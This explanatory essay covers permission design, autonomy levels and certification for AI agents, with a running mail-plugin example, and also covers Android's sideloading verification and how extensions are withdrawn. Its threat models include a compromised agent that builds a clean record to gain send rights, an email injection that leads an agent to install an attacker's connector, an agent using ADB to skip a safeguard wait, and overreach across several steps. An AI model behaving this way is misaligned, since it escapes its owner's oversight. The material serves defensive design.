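Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan describes the whole approach before work starts, so users have a reason to read it and can still change the direction of the work. Users may reject a plan because they dislike its approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they spot more danger in plans. Anthropic's experiment tested only individual commands.

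Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that a plan could improve safety if it includes explicit limits. They added one sentence to each request to specify what the agent could change, such as files in the test environment that belonged to a named person and project. The reviewers judged the same actions again. Claude Code's reviewer now missed 8% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's between 20% and 26% over two runs. Mistaken blocks also fell, to 3% or less for all three.

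Stating the limits improved the agents' own choices too. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the added sentence, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

The researchers took these limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were always complete and correct. A real user would forget some. An agent could help by drafting the limits for her to correct, and by checking with her whenever a request could cover someone else's property.

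A useful plan for the mail plugin might be "Find October's invoices in the Invoices folder and send up to ten to my accountant. Don't write to anyone else." Fixed rules could restrict the recipient and the number of messages, while an automated reviewer checks that each attachment is an October invoice. If the agent later needs to write to a supplier, it should submit a revised plan.

The user also needs a way to explain what she is refusing. If she stops a message because it has the wrong attachment, the agent should correct the attachment and try again. If she doesn't want the agent to contact her accountant at all, it should drop that approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish these two kinds of refusal.

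### What a person should still decide

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some of its customers go further. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these accounts as success stories, but they show that even enthusiastic users still make some decisions themselves.

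In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, perhaps because backups can make it reversible.

A person's decision is most valuable when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when she knows something the reviewer doesn't. Such requests also have to be rare enough for her to read them. For the mail plugin, that suggests the following division:

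| Action | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Search the Invoices folder | A fixed rule allows it |
| Save a draft | A fixed rule allows it |
| Send an invoice to the accountant under an approved plan | Fixed rules check the recipient and number; an automated reviewer checks the content |
| Write to a new recipient | The user |
| Send passwords or other secrets | A fixed rule blocks known secrets; the reviewer blocks anything else it recognises |

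When a message needs the user's approval, the plugin should show her the recipient, the full message and every attachment. The automated reviewer should check the message first and block it if it is clearly dangerous, because the user might otherwise approve it.

Users need to be able to choose, for each tool, whether they or an automated reviewer will approve its actions. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex, its automated reviewer covered either every tool in a session or none, so a user who wanted to approve outgoing mail herself would have had to answer all the agent's other requests too.

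## Raising and lowering an agent's level of autonomy

When a user stops approving outgoing mail and hands that job to an automated reviewer, she raises her agent's autonomy level without making the agent more capable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and treats it as a choice separate from the model's ability and the tools it can reach. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than one that has a browser and a mailbox but must ask before each step.

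The same agent can therefore work at different levels on different tasks. It might sort newsletters alone but ask before writing to a client.

### Five roles for the user

Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the role that the user keeps:

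| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | Controls the agent must offer | The mail plugin at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans; the agent helps when asked | Approval or a direct request before any action | She asks for a draft, edits it and sends it herself |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work | A shared view of progress, and a way to hand over control | The agent drafts replies to suppliers while she writes to clients; she can take over any draft |
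| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for her knowledge and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | The agent works through unpaid invoices and asks which supplier matters most |
| 4. Approver | The agent works until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approval requests, with conditions she can set | The agent sends invoices to her accountant, but asks before writing to anyone new |
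| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | An emergency off switch | The agent writes to whomever it chooses; she can read the log or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, but a working mailbox is not a closed environment. They recommend level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

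Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale where the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, those words describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. An administrator who reads that an agent works at "consultant level" needs to check which scale the vendor means.

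### Certificates from an outside body

A developer's own description of an agent's level may be wrong, so Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" from a third party, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company:

1. The developer gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
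2. The body runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, the body issues a certificate. It states the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and environment.
4. If any of these change, the developer has to renew the certificate. Renewal can be quicker if the change is minor.

The fourth step would be difficult on a platform with thousands of plugins. Installing the mail plugin changes a certified agent's tools, and no certifying body could test every combination that users might install. Certificates would work better for agents with a fixed set of tools.

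Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it scores below a chosen threshold, a user gives it increasing help, starting with approvals and then advice, until it passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed.

This procedure can confuse autonomy with ability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. An agent may fail without help because its developer built it to wait for approval, or because it is bad at the task. A certifying body would have to read the records of each attempt to tell which. The difference matters because only a built-in requirement to ask would still limit the agent once its model improved.

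### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

Companies often give an agent more autonomy after it has performed well. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept this as long as the user first sets a limit that no performance can raise. Their scheme would work like this for the mail plugin:

1. The user sets a ceiling, such as searching, drafting, and sending to her accountant and five suppliers. She also sets a lower starting point, such as searching and drafting only, and lists the changes that her permission will survive.
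2. Before each action, a monitor outside the agent's control checks for changes. If it finds one that is not on the list, it suspends the permission, even if the next action looks harmless.
3. The agent can give up authority at any time. To gain authority, or to exchange one kind for another, it has to meet the conditions for evidence that the user set at the start.
4. The monitor removes anything above the ceiling from the agent's request. If *B* is the ceiling, then:

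   active authority = requested authority ∩ *B*

5. Only the user can raise the ceiling, by granting a new permission.

A ceiling on autonomy is necessary because the agent often produces the evidence for its own promotion. A compromised agent could complete 300 harmless tasks to gain access to "send mail". If the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, only the ceiling guarantees the user a limit on what an attacker could do, however little authority the agent has today. If the highest level removes every limit, the user has no such guarantee, even while the agent is at the lowest level.

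A user who wants a guarantee stricter than the ceiling must require evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang still consider ordinary performance records useful for reducing honest mistakes.

They also recommend that unused authority lapse after a set number of steps or at the end of a phase of work. Otherwise, an agent that has earned permission to send mail will tend to keep it. The agent could earn a lapsed permission back in the same way, so expiry reduces the authority it usually holds without lowering the most it could obtain.

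Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old permission unsuitable:

| What changes | Example with the mail plugin | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, skills or memory | The platform switches the agent to a new model | Test the agent again, and continue only if the permission covers such a change |
| Tools and access | The plugin adds "delete mail" | Recalculate what the agent can do; reduce its authority or ask for a narrow new permission |
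| Delegation | The agent passes the invoices to a second agent | Give the second agent only what its part of the task needs |
| Phase of the task | The agent moves from drafting to sending | Require separate permission for the new phase |
| Source of instructions | The agent saves a stranger's email as a lasting rule | Track where the rule came from, and review serious actions |
| Safeguards | Someone turns off the approval rule | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

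The move from drafting to sending is easy to miss, because the agent has the same model and tools before and after it.

Surapani and colleagues describe a stricter way to detect changes. It ties the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that a change to any of these cancels the credentials. Zhang and Zhang object that exact matching would reject many harmless changes. For example, a mail agent that remembers a supplier's new phone number would need approval again. A list of acceptable changes avoids this, but two changes on the list can be dangerous together. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a new software component and an edited setting that jointly open a route to the network, but they don't solve this problem.

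The proof that the agent's actions stay within the ceiling depends on several conditions. One is that the monitor never underestimates what an action can do, which is hard to ensure for a remote server that could be sending hidden copies. The proof also treats each action separately, so the agent could still read a secret through one permission and reveal it through another.

Zhang and Zhang ran no experiments. For a first study, they suggest measuring how often old permissions survive a change, how often agents then exceed their original limits, how often harmless changes cause a suspension, and how often users have to approve the agent again.

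### When good evidence stops applying

An agent may also need less autonomy when its conditions change, even if the agent itself does not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to current conditions. Suppose the mail agent has passed tests on English invoices, and then its owner's company buys a business whose suppliers write in Portuguese. The test results are still correct, but they are weak evidence about how the agent will handle the new mail.

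Shajari's system responds to such a change in five steps:

1. It detects a change in the agent or its surroundings.
2. It finds the evidence that depended on the old conditions and sets aside whatever no longer applies.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "this agent can send invoices safely".
4. It applies the owner's policy to those claims and sets the agent's authority, always below a ceiling that the owner has declared.
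5. If the authority has changed, it gives the new authority a new version number. A gateway then rejects any action that carries approval under an old number.

The fifth step covers an approved action that is still in a queue when the agent loses authority. Stopping it also requires support from the service that carries it out, because a check at the gateway cannot stop an action that has already passed the gateway.

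Shajari tested the system on a trading agent with a simulated broker:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to buy a permitted share, an option outside its scope and an unlisted derivative | The share order reached the broker; the system refused the other two |
| A new model replaced the tested one | The agent lost authority, because the old model's evidence did not support the same claims about the new one |
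| The market moved outside the tested conditions, then returned | The agent fell from level A3 to A1, where it could only propose orders, and its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000; both recovered afterwards |
| Two owners with different policies faced the same change | The cautious policy gave A1, $1,000 and no live trading; the tolerant one gave A3, $5,000 and live trading |
| Someone changed the dashboard's colour theme | The agent's authority stayed the same |
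| The agent tried to use an approval from before a change in its authority | The gateway rejected the action |

These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses, which Shajari doesn't claim. He also didn't test promotion based on a good record. The agent regained authority only when the market returned to conditions that earlier evidence covered.

The test with two policies is the most relevant to the gatekeeper's power because both owners had identical evidence, yet one agent kept trading and the other stopped. Whoever writes the policy can therefore determine an agent's level of autonomy as much as the evidence does.

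### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the mail agent has the same chance *p* of getting each message wrong, and a mistake in one message doesn't affect the next. The chance that it sends *n* messages without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

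After 300 messages without a failure, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

A catalogue that sets levels for many users might need a confidence level above 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so 300 clean messages show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. A single failure in 300 messages raises the 95% bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the agent would need about 474 messages in total, with only that one failure, to bring it back to 1%.

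Even 0.1% may be too high. At that rate, a company whose agents send 2,000 messages a day would send two wrong ones daily.

The calculation can also mislead for several reasons.

An agent may have 3,000 error-free actions, of which 2,940 were searches and drafts and only 60 were sent messages. This record supports an estimated error rate below 0.1% for that mix of actions, but only below 5% for sending messages. A decision to give the agent more autonomy in sending messages should therefore depend on those 60 actions.

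If the agent sends 300 messages in ten batches and one wrong setting would spoil a whole batch, the record is closer to ten trials than to 300. After ten clean trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

**Overreach across several steps.** *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks in which every step looks reasonable but the agent exceeds its authority overall, for example by keeping private data after a one-off job. Whoever checks the agent's record should therefore judge whole tasks rather than single steps, and count overreach as a failure even when it does no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that most safety benchmarks for agents score the consequences of an action, not whether the agent had authority to take it.

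If the user notices only half of the agent's mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. She would probably never notice a hidden copy that the plugin's server sent, so her record contains almost no evidence about that risk.

When an agent's model is replaced, the 3,000 messages handled by the old model don't count as trials of the new one. A user who sends ten messages a day would need 300 working days to collect that many again, and the model would probably change before then. The platform could rerun stored tests on each new model, but these cover only the tasks that someone thought to include. It could also combine the records of many users, though combined records can hide poor results in an unusual mailbox.

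The rule relies on future messages resembling past ones, but an attacker will look for a message that makes the agent fail. If none of the 3,000 tasks contained a planted instruction, the record doesn't show how the agent handles prompt injection. The attacker can also wait until the agent has earned permission to send. A promotion therefore requires separate attack tests, and the testers should be free to adapt their attacks to the agent.

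### How people raise autonomy in practice

Most users raise an agent's autonomy without calculating anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code up to early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

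Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

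The data fit that explanation but don't prove that experience caused the change. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. More interruptions therefore do not mean that people caught more dangerous actions.

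Watching an agent and interrupting it works less well for mail than for coding, because a sent message can't be recalled. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. A user who has learned from coding that she can safely step in late may give an agent too much freedom to send mail.

Claude Code provided some of the supervision itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help, but a gatekeeper can't rely on them as a limit, because a new model might ask less often.

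### One level or several

With formal levels, someone would have to decide on each change in an agent's autonomy and record it, rather than letting autonomy shift gradually through habit. An organisation can also attach rules to each level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. Feng and colleagues add that levels can help developers combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that none of them would give, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

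A single autonomy level can hide large differences in risk. In an Anthropic study, Claude rated agents' actions separately for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. If an organisation set its controls by autonomy alone, it would supervise the reminders more strictly than the chemicals. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* also scores an agent's code on two measures, the impact it can have and the oversight it receives.

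Adjacent levels can also carry similar risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. If the user always approves, the two are about equally risky.

A gatekeeper can keep the advantages of formal levels by setting a separate level for each tool and task. In the mail plugin, "search mail" and "save draft" could start at level 4 within the Invoices folder, while "send mail" starts at level 1. Sending to the accountant could rise to level 4 after someone has checked 300 messages and found them correct, if the agent also passes attack tests run by someone other than its developer or the plugin's publisher. The user would still approve every new recipient, even after a long clean record. If the agent wrote to the wrong person, or the platform changed its model, "send mail" would return to level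 1 until the agent passed the tests again.

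## Allowing extensions the gatekeeper has not approved

A developer has to run a mail plugin many times before it is ready for review, so even a strict platform needs a way to run code it has not approved. Some people always need one. A company may build a connector to its own archive and never want to publish it. Security researchers install malicious extensions to study them. A developer whose government objects to her software may not be able to safely give the platform her name, and a company that competes with the platform's own mail product may not trust the platform to judge its plugin fairly.

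Gatekeepers also make mistakes. If a scanner blocks a harmless extension, people who can install it anyway don't have to wait for someone to correct the error.

The law sometimes prevents a gatekeeper from giving approval. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the company is not allowed to do business with people in sanctioned countries, so developers there cannot verify their identities. Google therefore leaves its checks off on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, where users can install any app.

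Criminals can use the same routes. A platform can try to keep them out, as Google did when it designed Android's main exception with one particular crime in mind.

### The phone scam behind Android's design

In November 2025, Google described a scam that it often sees in Southeast Asia. A caller tells the victim that her bank account is compromised and she must install a "verification app" to protect her money. He coaches her to ignore Android's warnings. The app is malware that intercepts her notifications. When she next logs in to her real banking app, the malware captures her security codes, and the scammer can use them to empty the account.

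A warning does little against someone who is on the line to explain it away. Google's "advanced flow" tries to separate the victim from the caller before she can install anything. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) and Google's own guidance describe these steps:

1. The user turns on Developer Options, a hidden settings menu, by tapping the phone's build number seven times.
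2. In that menu, she opens "Apps from unverified developers" and turns on the option to allow them.
3. She enters her screen lock and confirms that nobody is pressuring her.
4. She restarts the phone and waits 24 hours.
5. She returns to the setting and confirms her identity with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
6. She chooses whether to allow these apps for seven days or indefinitely.
7. Android still warns her when she installs one, but she can tap "Install anyway".

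The restart cuts off the phone call and any remote session the scammer is using to watch her screen. The wait gives her a day to calm down, ring her bank or mention the call to a relative. The wait also undermines the scammer's story that she must act before the money disappears.

The question about pressure is probably the weakest step, because a scammer who can coach a victim past a warning can also coach her to give the right answer. The wait is harder to get around, because the scammer has to keep the victim's trust overnight and call back the next day.

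Nobody yet knows how many people the delay will protect from scams. Google's March 2026 announcement cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, and puts worldwide losses at $442 billion. Those figures are for scams in general, and the announcement reports no trial of the delay.

The setting also applies to the whole phone. If a user chooses "indefinitely" to install one app she trusts, a scammer who calls a year later only has to get her past the final warning.

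Choosing seven days avoids this, but unregistered apps can be updated only while the flow is on, unless the user updates them from a computer. Someone who turns it on for a week to install a messaging app would stop getting the app's security fixes on the eighth day. Mishaal Rahman, Google's Android community engagement manager, defends the block on updates because an app that is already installed could later receive a malicious update. He is right about the danger, but the rule gives anyone who relies on unregistered apps a strong reason to choose "indefinitely".

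Google has removed some smaller annoyances. A user who turns the flow off has ten minutes to turn it back on without waiting another day. She can also switch off Developer Options after the setup, which helps if her banking app won't run with it enabled.

### Routes without the wait

Android Debug Bridge (ADB) is a tool for sending commands to a phone from a computer, usually over a USB cable. Google exempts it from verification and the wait so that developers can test unfinished apps. A scammer would find it hard to talk a frightened person through using ADB, because the victim would need a computer, the tool and the right command to type. Ordinary users who want an unregistered app face the same difficulty, and unless they turn on the advanced flow, they have to use ADB again for each update.

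Each of Google's limited accounts now covers 50 devices, which is enough for a teacher to share an app with a class but not for an anonymous developer to reach the public.

An app from an organisation's own store needs no verification on devices the organisation manages, because Google treats the administrator as having vetted it. Google's check still applies if someone downloads the same app elsewhere.

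### What Google has enforced since 30 September

In March 2026, Google wrote that from 30 September, apps would need a verified developer before anyone could install or update them on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Certified devices are those that ship with Google's services. The rule that took effect was narrower. On devices running Android 7 or later, it covers apps from seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store, and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion.

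The rule does not yet cover apps from other stores or apps that users download directly from a website, so it leaves out the scam that Google gave as its reason, in which a caller directs the victim to sideload an app. A fall in fraud in Brazil or Thailand this autumn would therefore be poor evidence that the 24-hour wait works.

A better test will come in 2027, once the worldwide rollout reaches direct downloads. Google set no date for that step in its announcement, quoted in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

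### What the critics object to

Google added the advanced flow and the limited accounts after students, hobbyists and experienced users objected to its original plan. Many critics still want Google to drop registration altogether. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse* reports that more than 40 organisations, including the privacy companies Proton and AdGuard, have signed an open letter against it.

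F-Droid objects on principle. In a passage that Tech Report quotes, it argues that people should be able to run whatever programs they want on their own computers, and compares registering developers to making writers register before they can publish. Google (2025) replied that sideloading "is not going away" and that verified developers can distribute their apps wherever they like. This did not help a developer who refuses to be verified. The advanced flow is a better answer, because it now lets the phone's owner run that developer's app after a day's wait.

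The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asks why Google needs to see a developer's driving licence to judge whether their app is safe. Google answers that verification is meant to make the developer accountable, not to evaluate the app. That purpose is coherent, but achieving it depends on Google recognising false identities, which certificate authorities on Windows have often failed to do.

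On its site, the Keep Android Open campaign calls the advanced flow a "deterrence mechanism" designed so that almost nobody will complete it. Google could settle this by publishing how many people start the process and how many finish. The campaign also objects that the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android, so Google could tighten or remove the flow at any time. Google does have this power, but the same delivery method lets it protect phones that no longer get new versions of Android, which are often the ones that most need protection.

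Signing keys also pose a practical problem, because developers have to register an app's name together with its signing key, but F-Droid normally builds apps from their source code and signs many of them itself. In the forum thread *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading*, one F-Droid user explains that a developer's registration would cover F-Droid's copy only if F-Droid could reproduce the developer's version exactly and distribute it with the developer's signature. The user expects few apps to qualify. Google lets developers register several keys for one app, so a developer could add F-Droid's key, but F-Droid would have to help each developer prove control of it.

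F-Droid is continuing in the meantime. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite of its store app. Once Google's rule applies to every source, F-Droid's users will need the advanced flow or ADB to install any app whose developer has not registered.

In an Android Authority reader poll, 79% of more than 7,300 respondents either thought the flow hurt Android's openness or accepted the reasoning but called it overkill. The respondents were enthusiasts who chose to answer, and the people the delay is meant to protect probably don't read Android Authority. The poll therefore measures annoyance among likely users of the flow better than it measures public opinion.

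### Testing Google's malware comparison

Google itself produced the figure of 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and its announcement doesn't explain how. Google also doesn't define malware there or specify whether the figure compares numbers of apps, numbers of installations, or the share of installations that were harmful.

If Google counted malicious apps, one criminal could greatly raise the total by releasing the same program under a thousand names, even if few people installed it. A rate per installation would be much closer to the risk that a user faces.

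Even a rate would hide large differences between sources. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100,000 installations from Google Play is malicious, compared with 90 in 100,000 from elsewhere. Suppose also that nine-tenths of the outside installations come from careful catalogues that are exactly as safe as Google Play, and the rest from links that strangers send. If *r* is the number of malicious installations per 100,000 from those links, then:

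0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *r* = 90, so *r* = 891

Google's average could still be 90 if the links were 891 times as dangerous as Google Play and the careful catalogues were no more dangerous than Google Play. People therefore can't use that average to judge how risky it is to install an app from F-Droid.

Google also uses its own scanners to compare its store with others. If they miss a type of malware, that malware may stay on Google Play and also go uncounted there. The rise from 50 times to 90 times is also hard to interpret, because malware outside the store may have increased, Google Play may have become cleaner, or Google may have improved its detection of sideloaded apps.

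Sideloading is probably still less safe than Google Play, because a scammer who can send a victim a link has little reason to submit his app for review. But the case for registration depends on how registered developers compare with unregistered ones when both distribute outside Google Play. Google should have the data to compare them, since it says registered apps already accounted for a large majority of installations from outside its store by June 2026.

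### Apple's arrangement in the European Union

Since March 2024, under EU competition rules, Apple has let iPhone users in the European Union install app stores run by other companies. The user downloads the store from its operator's website and approves the operator in the phone's settings, without having to wait a day.

Apple still has to approve the operator, and it checks every app those stores carry. Its notarization for Mac software is an automated malware scan, but for iPhone apps it also includes human review. The reviewers apply a shorter set of rules than the App Store's, mainly about whether an app is safe and does what it claims. Later in 2024, Apple also allowed downloads from developers' own websites, but at launch it limited these to established developers with an app that had passed a million first-time installations in the EU in the previous year.

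An iPhone user in the EU can therefore avoid Apple's store more easily than an Android user will be able to avoid Google's register, but she can't use these routes to install an app that Apple has refused to notarize. Apple's arrangement helps a company that wants to compete with the App Store, but does much less for an anonymous developer, who needs an Apple account either way. Android's arrangement is better for the anonymous developer but worse for a new store full of unregistered apps, because every customer would have to complete the advanced flow before installing any of them.

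Human review might also catch the fake banking app before a scammer could send it to anyone, which the 24-hour wait is not designed to do. But it means Apple can still veto any app in its rivals' stores.

### How agents accept unapproved extensions

Anthropic requires much less of its users than Google does. Anyone with a connector's address can add the connector to Claude, even if it is not in Anthropic's directory. Anthropic labels unlisted connectors "Custom", which means that nobody there has reviewed them. The label can affect some features, such as whether a connector may show embedded websites, but not which tools the connector offers.

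Allowing unapproved extensions suits a developer testing her own server or a company with a private one. For other connectors, Anthropic advises users to connect only to developers they trust, review the scopes they grant and watch for unexpected changes in how the tools behave. A user can follow the first two pieces of advice, but she has little chance of noticing if a remote mail server starts keeping copies of her messages, because nothing changes on her side.

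OpenAI does not allow plugins with automatic commands in its public directory, so people have to install them by hand. They include some of the most powerful plugins, because an automatic command can run without the model choosing to call a tool. An honest publisher may need such a command, for example to check code each time the agent edits a file. But a plugin installed by hand has not been through the directory's review, so it needs tighter limits on what it can access.

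### What an exception should cost, and for how long

The process for making an exception should hinder attackers more than users. Google's delay does this fairly well for phone scams, and the same scam could work through agents. A caller could persuade someone to add a "bank security" connector, then to ask her agent to send the connector the codes arriving in her mailbox.

A platform could require a one-day wait before an unreviewed connector first receives real private data. Developers could still use it immediately with a test mailbox of invented messages, so they would lose very little. A connector that only looks up train times would need no wait, provided the agent cannot pass it private data.

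The exception should also cover only one extension, not any unreviewed ones that come later. For a remote connector, that means one address and the list of tools the user saw when she approved it. If the mail plugin moves to another server or adds a "delete mail" tool, she should have to decide again. This is more work than Android's single switch, but it prevents an attacker from reusing a permission she gave to something else.

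A trial could last seven days, after which the platform asks whether she wants to keep the extension. She should be able to choose a longer period for a private tool she uses every day. Unlike on Android, the end of the trial should not leave her running old code without security fixes. An extension on her own machine should get updates signed with the same key while the exception lasts, and stop running when the exception ends. A remote connector should lose its connection and its access to her account at that point.

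Most other controls should stay in place, because skipping a catalogue's review is a decision about installation only:

| Control | Should the exception lift it? |
|---|---|
| The catalogue's review | Yes |
| The publisher's identity check | Yes, but the platform should show the server's address and explain that nobody has checked the publisher |
| The block on known malware | No; researchers can study malware on an isolated machine with no real accounts |
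| The employer's restrictions | No, though the employer can make its own exception for a private tool |
| The mail provider's scopes | No |
| Approval before sending mail | No; the user should approve every message until she has reason to trust the plugin |
| Caution about the tools' own labels | No; the platform should treat every tool as possibly destructive and open-world |

An employee may want a plugin that her company forbids. These rules would not let her use it with the company's mailbox, because she would also be risking her colleagues' and customers' messages. She could still use it with her own account on her own device.

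### A step that the agent cannot take

Google's design assumes that an attacker has to persuade a person, but when an agent is involved, persuading the agent may be enough. For example, the attacker could send an email saying that an invoice will open only after the agent adds a connector at a certain address. If the agent can change its own settings, run commands or click through a settings page in a browser, it might install the extension without its owner knowing.

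A delay is much weaker against this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to keep anyone on the phone and the email will still be in the mailbox tomorrow. The agent may even save the instruction in its memory and resume the installation when the wait is over. The delay helps only if the platform notifies the owner of the pending installation and she reads the message in time.

The exception therefore needs a step that only a person can take. A "yes" in the chat is a poor choice if other software can write to the same conversation. An emailed code would be useless for the mail plugin, because the agent can read it. A fingerprint or PIN on the owner's phone works better, as long as the agent doesn't control the phone. On a computer, the confirmation should appear in a window that the agent can't see or click.

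A coding agent could use ADB, which is meant for developers, to install an app on a phone without the 24-hour wait. The agent would need access to the command line of a computer that the phone's owner has already authorised. Typing a command was a reasonable test of expertise when only people typed commands, but it is a weaker test now that agents can do it too. The owner can prevent such installations by withdrawing the computer's authorisation when she has finished testing, and a platform could require her to confirm each installation on the phone.

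The owner also needs to know what she is confirming. The agent may describe the connector in words taken from the attacker's email, so the platform should write the confirmation itself, showing the server's address, the tools, the access they request and the document or message that led the agent to propose the connector. People approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and owners would probably approve many bad connectors too if requests kept appearing while they worked. It would be safer for the agent to add its proposal to a list in the owner's settings, which she can open when she has time. If she refuses a connector, the platform should block the agent from proposing the same address again unless she removes the block herself.

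## Withdrawing an extension that people already use

A platform can refuse a connector cheaply before anyone has installed it. If the platform learns that the mail plugin has been sending hidden copies of messages, thousands of people may already rely on the plugin. Companies tend to call any response to this "removing" the plugin, but there are five different things a platform might do:

| Act | Effect on the mail plugin | What it leaves in place |
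|---|---|---|
| Delisting | The catalogue stops showing the plugin | Installed copies, and sometimes a direct link that still works |
| Blocking new installs | The catalogue stops supplying the plugin, or agents refuse to install it | Installed copies |
| Disabling installed copies | Agents that have the plugin stop using it | Its access to the mailbox, and any changes it has made |
| Revoking the publisher's certificate | Devices stop trusting code that the company signed | The company's remote server, which runs no matter what users' devices trust |
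| Undoing the damage | Someone removes whatever the plugin added and changes exposed passwords | Messages that outsiders have already read |

Mistakes do more harm further down this list. If the platform wrongly delists the plugin, the mail company loses some new customers. If the platform wrongly disables installed copies, every user's agent stops handling mail, perhaps in the middle of a working day. A wrongly revoked certificate can also break the company's other software.

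### How a block reaches a device

A certificate authority that revokes a certificate has to inform every machine that might run the publisher's code. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main methods. A certificate revocation list gives the serial number of each revoked certificate and the date its revocation takes effect. Machines have to download the whole list periodically, even if only one entry has changed. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a machine queries the authority's server about a single certificate.

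OCSP uses less bandwidth than downloading a list, but each query can reveal whose software someone is opening, and when. Downloading a list doesn't reveal this, because everyone gets the same one.

A store can also have a kill switch that doesn't use certificates. It publishes a list of banned extensions, and each browser or agent fetches the list and disables any extension on it. The store can ban version 2.3 of the mail plugin and leave version 2.2 running. Revoking a certificate is less precise, because it affects everything the company signed with that certificate after a chosen date.

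All these methods depend on how often devices check. If they check once every 24 hours, at times spread evenly over the day, a block takes 12 hours on average to reach a device that is always on. A laptop that is switched off gets the block only after its owner turns it on again.

### When the check gets no answer

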